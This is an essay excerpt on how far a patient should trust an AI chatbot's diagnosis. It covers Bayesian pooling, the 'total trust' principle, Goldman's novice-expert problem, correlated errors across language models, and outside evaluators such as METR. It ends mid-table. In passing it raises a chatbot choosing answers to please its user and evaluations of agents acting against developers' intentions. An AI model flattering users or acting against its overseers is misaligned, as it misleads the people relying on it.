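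In 100 cases like hers, both will be right in 63 and both wrong in 3. Only the chatbot will be right in 27, and only she will be right in 7. So when they agree, their answer is 95.5% likely to be right (63 out of 66). When they disagree, the chatbot's answer is 79.4% likely to be right (27 out of 34).

Zagzebski's argument is therefore correct that if she has to pick an answer, she should always pick the chatbot's, which makes her right 90 times in 100. If she instead picked her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she would still be right in the 63 cases where both are right, but in only half of the 34 where just one of them is right, so her accuracy would fall to 80%.

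It does not follow that she should be 90% confident every time. The 90% is an average over cases where she and the chatbot agree and cases where they disagree, and she knows which kind of case she is in. A common way to score a degree of confidence is to square its distance from the truth (1 if the answer is true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. If she is 90% confident in every answer the chatbot gives, her expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.090. If she uses 95.5% when they agree and 79.4% when they disagree, it is 0.084. The gain is small, but it comes entirely from the reasons she would set aside under preemption. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue more generally that preemption is false given reasonable assumptions about reliability.

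The calculation amounts to multiplying odds. The chatbot's answer starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Her agreement multiplies them by 7/3, giving 21 to 1, and her disagreement multiplies them by 3/7, giving 27 to 7. If *p* is the probability she gave the answer by herself and *q* is the probability the chatbot gives it, the combined probability is

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, prefer this rule to splitting the difference, partly because it gives the same result whatever order a person takes in the evidence. When the patient and the chatbot agree, splitting the difference would leave her 80% confident. That is lower than the chatbot's own confidence, even though she has just found a second reason to believe the answer.

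### When the chatbot already has her reasons

All of this depends on the errors being independent, which is plausible if her answer rests on the sore neck she never mentioned to the chatbot. Suppose instead that the chatbot has already considered everything she has, and that she disagrees with it only when she slips. Say she reaches the chatbot's answer in 75% of cases and the opposite in the other 25%, and that her slips are equally common whether the chatbot is right or wrong. She is still right 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). But the chatbot is right 90% of the time whether or not she agrees with it, so her opinion adds nothing and she should adopt its confidence. If she multiplies the odds, she counts the same evidence twice.

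| How she sets her confidence | Expected squared error if errors are independent | Expected squared error if the chatbot already has her reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the chatbot | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Averages her confidence with the chatbot's | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| Adopts the chatbot's 90% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Multiplies the odds | 0.084 | 0.095 |

I suspect that much of the dispute over preemption is about which of the last two columns describes ordinary life.

 

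Copying the chatbot's answer works better than averaging it with your own, but that choice matters much less than whether you use its answer at all.

### When overriding pays

A patient who overrides the chatbot gains accuracy only if she is right in more than half of those cases. Suppose the errors are again independent, and she overrides the chatbot in the 10 of 34 disagreements where she feels certain. If she is right in 6 of those 10, her accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If she is right in 4, it falls to 88%. To gain, she has to be more reliable than the chatbot across all the cases where she feels certain, including those where they agree. If the chatbot is still 90% accurate in those cases, she must be more than 90% accurate.

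Lackey suggests that a person should follow an authority unless she is certain it is wrong. Bokros (2021), who judges ways of responding to authority purely by how close they bring people to the truth, objects that this policy presupposes a reliable way of spotting the authority's mistakes. Someone who could reliably spot them would be better placed than the authority on those claims, so it would no longer be an authority for her on them. The objection is fair if we assign authority claim by claim, as Bokros does. But a patient who thinks of a chatbot as an authority on hands in general can still benefit from knowing which questions about hands it gets wrong.

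Keren proposed suspending judgement in some disagreements instead. If the patient does this in all 34, she ends up with 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, instead of 90 and 10. She gives up 27 true beliefs to avoid 7 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is at least about four times as bad as a true one is good, as it may well be for some diagnoses. Bokros replies that suspending judgement means moving to 50% confidence, which reduces accuracy whenever the authority does better than chance. The patient's expected squared error in a disagreement would be 0.25, against 0.17 if she kept the chatbot's 90%.

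### Doubts about the source

The example so far assumes the patient knows that the chatbot is 90% reliable on her question. In practice, she may suspect that the question is in an area where its answers are no better than chance. Suppose she thinks this is 20% likely, and that she would be right 70% of the time in either area. Given what she knows, the chatbot's reliability is then 82% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%), and if they disagree, its answer is 66% likely to be true. She should still accept it, but with much less confidence than before.

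If she puts the chance of guessing at 60%, the chatbot's expected reliability is 66%, which is below her own. After a disagreement, its answer is only 45% likely to be true, so she should keep her own view. At a 50% chance of guessing, their answers would be equally likely to be true. The chatbot's performance on the questions it can handle is the same in these cases, and it may have given her the same answer in the same words.

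Bokros turns this kind of doubt into a rule. Complete deference means adopting the source's confidence as one's own. Weighted deference means taking an average:

new confidence = *w* × (source's confidence) + (1 − *w*) × (own earlier confidence)

Here *w* is one's confidence, after hearing the answer, that the source is better placed. If *w* is 1, the rule reduces to complete deference.

The phrase "having heard the answer" matters because a disagreement raises the chance that the chatbot is guessing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chatbot that already has the patient's reasons is guessing. It will disagree with her half the time if it is guessing and a quarter of the time if it is not, so a disagreement raises the chance of guessing to one third. Her confidence in its answer should be 90% if it is not guessing and 30% if it is, so her new confidence should be two thirds of 90% plus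 one third of 30%, which is 70%. If the chance of guessing was 60% to begin with, a disagreement raises it to 75%, and her new confidence should be 45%.

Bokros concludes that the preemption view is right only for someone who is certain that the source is superior, and that, because hardly anyone should be certain, the total evidence view is right in almost all other cases. The two views often differ very little in practice. For example, a chatbot might give a 90% probability to an answer that a patient had given 30%. If she is 98% sure that the chatbot is better placed to judge, she should end up 88.8% confident in the answer, compared with 90% under preemption.

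The average is unsuitable when she has evidence that the source lacks, as Bokros acknowledges. For such cases, Bokros discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's proposal that she believe what the source would believe if it had her evidence too. An amateur detective who finds a clue the police have missed should ask what the chief inspector would make of it. He may be unable to tell, because a clue that seems to point to one suspect may fit the inspector's case against another. There are also more general objections to averaging. *Testimony as evidence*, which takes compatibility with Bayesian updating as its standard, defends averaging against some of them but raises further problems. Multiplying odds has uses beyond the two-party case, and *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts.

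The results so far also depend on assuming even prior odds. If taking 4,000 pills an hour had a one-in-a-million chance of being good advice before the doctor recommended it, testimony that multiplies the odds by 9 raises that chance to only about nine in a million. Bokros defends Zagzebski's reply to this case similarly, arguing that the patient might be 99% sure that the doctor knows better but 99.9999% sure that nobody should take that many pills.

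### A source that doubts itself

A source may also be unsure whether it deserves deference. Suppose a hospital has audited two diagnostic systems, A and B, and will rely on whichever did better, but has not published the result. A patient thinks each system is equally likely to have done better. She treats the better system as the expert, and each system assigns some probability to being the better one.

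The simplest formal principle of deference is Reflection. Write π for the patient's probabilities, *P* for the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of probabilities that the expert might have. Reflection requires that, for any claim *q*,

π(*q* | *P* = ρ) = ρ(*q*)

In words, when she supposes that the expert has certain opinions, she should have them too under that supposition. But A may be only 90% confident that it is the better system, even if it is. Reflection then requires her, when she supposes that A is the better system, to be 90% confident that it is. But probability theory requires her to be certain, since that is what she is supposing. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert "modest" if it is less than certain that it is the expert, and nobody can satisfy Reflection while leaving open that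 the expert is modest.

New Reflection repairs this by asking what the expert would think if it learned that it was the expert:

π(*q* | *P* = ρ) = ρ(*q* | *P* = ρ)

A would then be certain that it is the better system, and the patient is also certain of this when she supposes it is true. But New Reflection puts almost no limits on the probabilities the expert assigns before it learns this. Suppose that whichever system is better gives itself only a 20% chance of being better. It would still become certain on learning the truth, so the patient satisfies New Reflection. Yet if she lets the better system bet a dollar for her at even odds on which system won the audit, it will back the loser every time, whereas she would break even on average by choosing for herself.

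Dorst and colleagues propose a principle between these two, which they call total trust. Let E_π(*X*) be the patient's estimate of some quantity *X*, and E_P(*X*) the expert's. She totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

E_π(*X* | E_P(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

If the patient learns that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, her own estimate should also be at least *t*, but it need not match the expert's. This requirement rules out the system that always backs the loser. It allows a modest expert that gives itself 90% if it is A and 80% if it is B, because whichever system won is closer to the truth than the patient's 50%.

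The principle has to cover quantities, such as the payoff of a gamble, as well as the probabilities of single claims. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possibilities in which a person trusts the expert about every claim, even conditionally on other claims, but should not let the expert decide for her. A gamble pays 29 in the first possibility and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. She gives these possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. She therefore expects to lose 0.26, but the expert would accept the gamble whatever its opinions turned out to be.

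Their main result is that, when there are finitely many possibilities, a person totally trusts an expert exactly when, for every decision she might face, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose with its own probabilities as by choosing with hers. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable here if anyone who uses it expects her own estimate to score better than any other fixed number.

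The word "every" is important because squared error, which was used earlier to compare the patient's options, cannot establish by itself that someone should hand over all her decisions to an expert. Dorst and colleagues describe a person who expects the expert to have a lower squared error than she does on every claim, but who would become only 80% confident of something on learning that the expert is at least 90% confident of it. She does not totally trust the expert.

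Total trust also requires her prior probabilities to be averages of those the expert might have. Suppose she is already 95% sure that A won the audit, while the better system would put the probability that A won at 90% if it is A and 20% if it is B. She would pay 93 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if A won, but the better system would turn it down either way, so she cannot think that its choice is at least as good as hers.

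### An overconfident adviser

Most advisers are worth trusting on some subjects only, and here total trust and Reflection come apart even if the adviser has no self-doubt. *Local Trust*, a post that explains the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, a weather forecaster whose confidence in rain is always 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Over 60 days, her forecasts would look like this:

| Alice's confidence in rain | Days | Days with rain |
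|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 |
| 25% | 24 | 6 |
| 0% | 12 | 0 |

When Alice is 75% confident, it rains on only 70% of days, so she is slightly overconfident. Someone who knows this should not copy her 75%, so they don't satisfy Reflection. But on the 24 days when she is at least 75% confident, it rains on 18, which is exactly 75%. The condition also holds at the other thresholds, and in the downward direction that total trust about a single question also requires (if her confidence is at most *t*, the listener's should be at most *t*).

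Suppose someone can pay 72 cents each day for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains. Without a forecast, he thinks rain is 40% likely and declines, so he makes nothing. Alice would accept on the 24 days when she is at least 75% confident. She would pay $17.28 and collect $18, a profit of 72 cents, even though she would lose 40 cents overall on the days when she is overconfident. If he can see her forecasts and correct them for overconfidence, he will bet only on the 4 days when she is certain, and make $1.12.

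The same reasoning works for any price *c*. When Alice's confidence is above *c*, she accepts the bet, and total trust guarantees that rain is likely enough to justify it, so he does at least as well as by never betting. When her confidence is below *c*, she declines, and total trust guarantees that rain is too unlikely to justify the bet, so he does at least as well as by always betting. Without her forecast, his only options are to always bet or never bet.

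With most chatbots, a user can read the answer, discount its stated confidence, and then decide for herself. If her only choices were to let an overconfident chatbot settle the question or to settle it without the chatbot, she could reasonably let the chatbot settle it. The case for handing over the decision is stronger when a system has to act before anyone can read its output.

### What the results assume

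In these theorems, the source decides using its own probabilities but the user's aims. The patient wants the diagnosis that leads to the best treatment for her. If a chatbot chooses its answers partly to please her, the fact that it knows more about nerves than she does is not enough reason to let it choose.

The equivalence between total trust and letting the source decide also depends on there being finitely many possibilities. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson 2026) shows that it can fail in both directions when there are infinitely many. In one example, somebody flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If there are *i* flips, the source learns only that there were at least *i*. It then chooses a bet that pays 2^*i* if there were more than *i* flips, so it never wins. A novice totally trusts this source, but would expect to do better by picking any one of the bets in advance.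 The example needs payoffs that grow without limit, and Weatherson grants that such models may not be useful. He does not think we can dismiss infinite models just because people are finite, since a model of somebody thinking about a circle may be better than one in which she thinks about a polygon with a vast number of sides.

Weatherson reports a proof by Dmitri Gallow that a person cannot satisfy Reflection towards each of two sources, think that they might disagree, and plan to settle on a fixed weighted average of their probabilities if they do. Weatherson constructs a case in which a person can defer to both sources by letting the weights vary. One source has better evidence than the other, but she does not know which. The source with the more extreme opinion is probably better informed, so she gives it more weight. This inference is less reliable if the sources give extreme opinions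 without strong evidence, and a chatbot that is equally emphatic about everything gives her no such clue.

Above all, the results take the user's opinion of the source as given. Total trust is a relation between two sets of probabilities, and a follower can have total trust in a guru. *Local Trust* explains, in a reply to a reader, that whether you trust Alice in this sense depends on how you would react to her forecasts, and that her actual calibration does not settle it. If it rained on only 10 of the 20 days when she was 75% confident, the man who let her place his bets would lose $3.28 while expecting, reasonably or not, to gain 72 cents.

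The simpler arithmetic is just as vulnerable to wrong estimates. If the patient believes the chatbot is right 90% of the time when it is really right 60% of the time, always following it lowers her accuracy from 70% to 60%. If the chatbot really is right 90% of the time but she believes she is right 95% of the time, she will override it whenever they disagree and stay at 70%. In both cases she weighs the two opinions correctly but uses figures she had no good reason to accept.

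## How can a non-expert tell whether an AI is reliable?

To get better figures, the patient has to find out how often the chatbot is right about hands without knowing much about hands herself. Philosophers call the question of how someone who cannot judge a subject can justifiably judge who is reliable about it the novice–expert problem. Plato raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Alvin Goldman tried to show in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that novices can sometimes do better, and most later work on the problem starts from his article.

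Goldman mainly considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. A scientist in the same field could compare their views with her own, but a novice has no views of her own that she would rely on. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still ask whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. For intellectual expertise, he suggests five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including the credentials they award), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

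### How an esoteric claim becomes checkable

A statement is esoteric for a person if it belongs to the experts' domain and she cannot find out for herself whether it is true, and exoteric if she can find out. A patient cannot tell for herself that her median nerve is compressed, so that statement is esoteric for her, but she can tell that her little finger feels normal, so that one is exoteric. Track records seem useless to novices because an expert's past answers are esoteric for them, and someone who could check those answers would hardly need the expert.

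Goldman's solution is that the same statement can be esoteric (novices can't check it) from one position and exoteric (they can) from another. He gives the example of a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, novices can infer that she has information and methods they lack, without learning any astronomy. Similarly, someone who has no idea what is wrong with an air conditioner can see that it runs after a mechanic has worked on it. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks an effective medicine out of tens of thousands.

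The chatbot's claims about the patient's hand can become exoteric too. If it predicts that a splint will stop her waking at night, she can wear one and see whether it does. But one success is weak evidence, since numbness sometimes goes away without treatment. Goldman's test is whether treated systems recover faster than untreated ones, and she can't learn that from a single case.

### Arguments that cost nothing to produce

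Goldman distinguishes two ways of learning from an argument. A listener can become justified in accepting the premises and see that they support the conclusion, as the patient partly did with her little finger. Or she can judge how well the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, she may take this as a sign that the first is better informed, even though she cannot assess the answers. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may indicate that an expert has met the objections before, but he warns that coaching can produce the same fluency.

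A person usually needs some knowledge, or at least some preparation, to produce a ready rebuttal, but a language model can produce one even when it is wrong about the question. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, applies Goldman's criteria to LLMs and concludes that ready rebuttals do not reveal their expertise, because a model can respond to almost any objection, whereas a human expert with no good reply might say nothing. For example, if a chatbot produces a fluent rebuttal 99% of the time when its answer is right and 98% of the time when it is wrong (invented figures), a fluent rebuttal multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 99/98, which barely changes them.

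The patient can test this herself by opening a new conversation, telling the chatbot that a doctor has said the problem is in her neck, and asking it to defend that diagnosis. If it argues for the neck diagnosis as fluently as it did for the wrist diagnosis, its fluency wasn't evidence for either one.

A chatbot's conversational style can also make its answers seem better than they are. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, point out that chatbots say "I", take follow-up questions, and sometimes display an answer word by word, as if someone were typing. They argue that this encourages people to treat a chatbot as a kind of person and to trust it more, while most users know nothing about its training data or how it works. They wrote about 2023 chatbots, and current ones are much better at conversation.

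The patient can still learn something from a chatbot's arguments. Špecián (2024) suggests in *Machine Advisors* that LLMs advising a democratic assembly could debate each other and offer dissenting opinions. A patient who had two chatbots debate the cause of her numb hand might learn that her sore neck is relevant and mention it to a doctor, even if she could not tell which chatbot had won.

### When a second chatbot agrees

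Suppose she asks a second chatbot instead, and it also names her wrist. Goldman measures how much such agreement is worth with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the evidence if a claim *H* is true, divided by the probability of getting it if *H* is false. If *X*(*H*) means that source *X* believes *H*, the ratio for one source is

P(*X*(*H*) | *H*) / P(*X*(*H*) | not-*H*)

When a second source, *Y*, agrees, we multiply this by

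P(*Y*(*H*) | *X*(*H*) and *H*) / P(*Y*(*H*) | *X*(*H*) and not-*H*)

A guru's blind follower believes whatever the guru believes, whether or not it is true. Both probabilities in the second ratio are then 1, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence, even though he is exactly as reliable as the guru. The same is true if *Y* follows *X* only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to follow *X* when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". *Y*'s agreement is evidence only if he is more likely to agree with *X* when *X* is right. This can happen if *Y* has separate evidence, such as an experiment of his own, or if he examines *X*'s reasons and is prepared to reject them.

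Suppose two chatbots are each right 90% of the time on questions with two answers that are equally likely beforehand. After hearing one chatbot's answer, the patient should be 90% confident in it. If their errors are independent, agreement should make her 98.8% confident. But if the second chatbot repeats 60% of the first one's errors, it must also repeat about 95.6% of the first one's correct answers to be right 90% of the time overall. Agreement should then make her only 93.5% confident, and Goldman's second ratio falls from 9 to about 1.6.

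| In 100 questions | Errors independent | Second chatbot repeats 60% of the first's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| They disagree | 18 | 8 |
| Confidence after they agree | 98.8% | 93.5% |
| The first chatbot's errors that the second exposes | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

When the two chatbots disagree, each is right half the time in both columns, so her confidence should fall from 90% to 50%. A second chatbot is therefore more useful for finding errors than for confirming answers. But if it shares most of the first one's errors, it will miss most of them.

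Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that a dependent source adds no evidence, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. One objection to the principle is that a follower may have chosen his guru well. If the patient knows little about the guru, a sensible person's decision to follow him is some evidence that he is reliable. Similarly, a small company that trained its chatbot on the answers of a larger company's model presumably thought that model was good. But this is evidence of the model's general reliability, so the patient should not count it again every time the two chatbots agree.

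DuVall counts it in favour of LLMs that they usually agree with the consensus in a field. That is useful to a patient who does not know what neurologists think. However, if a model agrees with neurologists because it learned from their writing, its agreement is not further evidence that they are right.

### How similar are the errors of different models?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs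 differed. This 60% differs from the one in the patient's example because it leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong, so it doesn't tell us how often a second model would catch the first one's error.

In a more recent experiment that comes closer, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) had language models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The errors in the patient's example have the same correlation, so the example is realistic for strong models, at least on this task.

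Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average error correlation *r*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The three models therefore provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. This figure measures how much averaging reduces statistical uncertainty and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Across the six frontier models tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and at 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

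Smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right only about 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the frontier models. With these numbers, agreement from the weaker model raises the patient's confidence from 90% to about 93.2%, nearly as much as agreement from a second model that is right 90% of the time but shares most of the first one's errors.

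Other studies also mostly find that models' errors are dependent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, adding a checking model from a different family did not reduce shared errors. Across the six set-ups, the second stage improved accuracy most (by 10 points) where its errors were least like those of the model it replaced, and least (by 3 points) where they were most alike. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because a user has to know which model is best before she can follow it.

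In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the probabilities of 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, each has an error of 70 points, but neither has necessarily made a mistake. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also reports an exception to the general pattern of correlated errors. The error patterns of Claude and Gemini, the two best models on its 62 tasks, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the other eight models averaged 0.90 with each other.

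The correlation between chatbots' errors varies a great deal with the models and the task, and the patient doesn't know how high it is for questions about numb hands. A second chatbot's agreement should raise her confidence a little, but she shouldn't assume that its errors are independent because a different company makes it.

### Benchmarks, evaluators and regulators

Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement, since the people who award it are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. A chatbot has no degree, and as DuVall notes, experts can approve it only by checking its outputs. The closest equivalent to a degree is a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. For example, someone in Colombia with no legal training can read that the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of a set of legal questions correctly. A non-expert can use such a figure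 to judge a model's reliability, provided that the answer key is correct and the questions resemble their own.

Testers sometimes use other language models to mark the answers, so errors that models share can also distort the scores. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a marker exaggerated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their answers as correct when they made the same mistakes it did. It also underrated better models. Hossain and colleagues had ten AI judges compare good responses with worse ones. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples of 100 pairs when they counted every vote as independent evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. A layperson reading a published ranking would not know which method the testers had used.

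Outside evaluators can see much more than the public. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). METR also said that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

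An outside evaluator's favourable report is weaker evidence when the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, so readers can at least take it into account.

A larger difficulty for the patient is that these evaluators mostly don't test what she needs to know. METR examined how well models carry out software tasks and whether AI agents might act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. A system could pass all such tests and still be poor at telling wrists from necks. The patient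 also cannot assume that a regulator has filled the gap. The AI policy newsletter *Transformer* criticized government testing in an April 2026 issue titled *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

### Who gains if she believes it?

Goldman thinks novices can often find evidence of an expert's interests more easily than evidence of the expert's competence. He cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found that 38% of published studies of new cancer drugs sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can see from these figures that sponsorship may have influenced the conclusions, even without knowing anything about cancer.

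Špecián sees an advantage for LLMs here, because they have no careers to advance and no personal conflicts of interest. But their developers have commercial interests, and DuVall points out that a developer could adjust a model's training to favour certain outputs. A developer wants users to come back, which gives it a reason to make answers accurate but also a reason to make them agreeable. It also benefits when people think its product is reliable, so the test scores it chooses to publicise are weaker evidence than scores on a test somebody else chose.

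How much a developer's financial interest matters depends on the question. A developer that sells subscriptions gains nothing if the patient blames her wrist rather than her neck, but a company that sells splints through its chatbot profits. Goldman's criterion works best when one adviser has a bias and its rival does not. He warns that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to notice. All companies that sell chatbots benefit if people trust chatbots, so the patient will not discover a bias toward trusting them by comparing chatbots from different companies.

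### How can a novice learn a track record?

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, though novices can only occasionally find them out. A patient using a chatbot can start collecting a track record by asking questions whose answers she can check. Twenty correct answers in a row may impress her, but a chatbot that is wrong one time in seven would still get twenty in a row right nearly 5% of the time. A worse problem is that she can mostly check only answers she already knows or can easily look up, and she wants the chatbot for questions whose answers she can't check. An astronomer's correct prediction of an eclipse is good evidence because the question was still hard when the astronomer answered it.

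Forecasts made in advance have the same advantage. Spiro tested three models on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The models' average squared errors were between 0.161 and 0.183, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. But the models answered after the events had happened, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. Spiro therefore flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were both very confident and right. Without those questions, the errors rose to between 0.212 and 0.248, and the worst model did hardly better than always answering 50%.

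The correction probably goes too far, since it also excludes any event that all three models had genuinely foreseen. Still, an astronomer shows no skill by announcing an eclipse that happened last year. To use a track record, a novice has to know both whether the source's answers were right and when it gave them, and a public benchmark score usually shows only whether they were right.

Goldman also lets novices infer that people trained by proven experts are experts themselves. It is less safe to infer that a new version of a chatbot is reliable because the previous one was. A university examines its students before giving them degrees, but the patient has no reason to think that anyone tested the latest version on hands before it replaced the one she trusted.

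### Does it take an expert to recognise one?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's criteria pick out reliable experts, but argues that novices cannot apply them well when they most need help, because doing so takes expertise they lack. Agreement among scientists counts for more if they are suitably independent, but scientists also constantly, and rightly, depend on each other's work. Telling how much dependence is too much takes detailed knowledge of the field. Track records are also hard to interpret. If a car's new brake pads work well, the mechanic is evidently good at fitting them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing.

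An expert who judges a dispute outside her own field commits what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, and her judgements there are usually unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who judges between experts does much the same thing with even less preparation.

He thinks that in practice people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust a person with a degree from one of them. Someone who doubts climate change may be just as attentive to credentials, but look for endorsement from institutions that share those doubts. The criteria work for people who already trust the right sources, but telling the climate doubter to check credentials more carefully won't help.

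Much of what the patient could learn about her chatbot fits this description. She might trust METR because a newspaper she trusts quotes it. She needs somebody else to measure a correlation before she can work out how much a second chatbot's agreement is worth. Levy's objection applies to chatbots better than his own example suggests. He mentions ChatGPT as an easy case because anybody can see when it breaks down and produces nonsense, but the patient has to worry about a wrong diagnosis that reads exactly like a right one.

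I think the objection is weaker against track records. Levy draws his evidence from lasting disputes, such as those over climate change and COVID lockdowns, and in some of them people have worked hard to obscure the facts. He says that when a record is easy to read, the dispute tends not to last, so we have usually used the record already. This explains why track records look useless in the disputes he discusses, but it also implies that they settle others. People in Santa Fe can notice that the sky has gone dark without first trusting astronomers. A new chatbot has no long history of dispute, so people could still learn something from a record that is easy to read.

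Levy advises spending less effort on teaching novices to choose experts and more on improving the conditions in which they trust. When trade spread beyond people who knew each other, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, so governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways to establish trust. Levy wants similar arrangements for information, so that more reliable news sources reach more people, genuine experts are easier to find than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-validated claims. He admits that this will be hard to do without giving governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse.

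An independent body might test each new version of a chatbot on common medical complaints and publish the failures, and the developer might have to display the results beside the chatbot's answers. A patient would then not have to test the chatbot herself, just as she doesn't test her pills. She would only need to know that the body exists and has no stake in the outcome.

### Does AI make the problem easier?

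In one respect, it clearly does. No neurologist is going to sit an exam of 5,000 diagnostic questions, and the patient cannot look up how often hers has been right. A tester can put 5,000 questions to a chatbot and estimate its accuracy on questions of that kind to within about one percentage point. The result then holds for everyone who uses the same version, whereas a doctor's record concerns only that doctor. (What such a record implies for the patient's own question is a further matter.)

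But she does not see any of this happen, so she has to decide whether to trust the testers instead of the chatbot. She has to assume that their answer key is right, that the model had not seen the questions in training, that they tested the version she is using, and that they would have published a bad result.

This is often a good exchange, because there are far fewer testers than experts, and rival testers can repeat each other's work if the questions are available. It helps most when the answer key is based on what later happened to real patients, since someone without medical training can eventually see whether a hand recovered. If the key is based only on a panel of doctors' opinions, the patient is still trusting doctors, but indirectly, through a tester and a chatbot.

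We should also ask what a non-expert would do without the chatbot. Špecián points out that experts are scarce in most of the world, and that even people who can afford them have to find them, book them and accept limited time with them. An LLM answers immediately. He also argues that it makes expertise easier to use, since a layperson can ask for a plainer explanation, steer the conversation towards the decision she has to make, and get help combining knowledge from several disciplines. He was writing about members of democratic assemblies, but a patient who cannot see a neurologist for six months stands to gain at least as much.

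For her, the chatbot only has to be enough better than her own guess to be worth believing, which is easier to establish than whether it is as good as a neurologist. But understanding the answer does not make her better at judging it, and the advantages Špecián describes depend on the answer usually being right.

The chatbot can also help her check it. She can ask what she should expect to notice over the next month if the problem is in her wrist and what she should expect if it is in her neck, write down both answers, and see which better matches what happens. She would still be trusting the chatbot about how the two conditions differ, so it would be sensible to show the list to a nurse or a pharmacist, who is less likely to make the same mistakes.

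## What do past accuracy and stated confidence show about the next answer?

Suppose a tester has asked the patient's chatbot 5,000 medical questions, and it got 90% of them right. The patient trusts the tester, and the answer key is correct. But the 90% is an average over thousands of other complaints, and she has a single question about her hand. The average is evidence about the chatbot's answer to her question only if that question is similar in relevant ways to the ones in the test.

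Her question belongs to many groups at once. It is a medical question, a question about a hand, and a question about a numb hand from someone with a sore neck. The chatbot may have a different success rate in each group, and the rules of probability do not tell her which rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The tester's full results (again invented) might look like this:

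| Group of questions | Number | Right | Success rate | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
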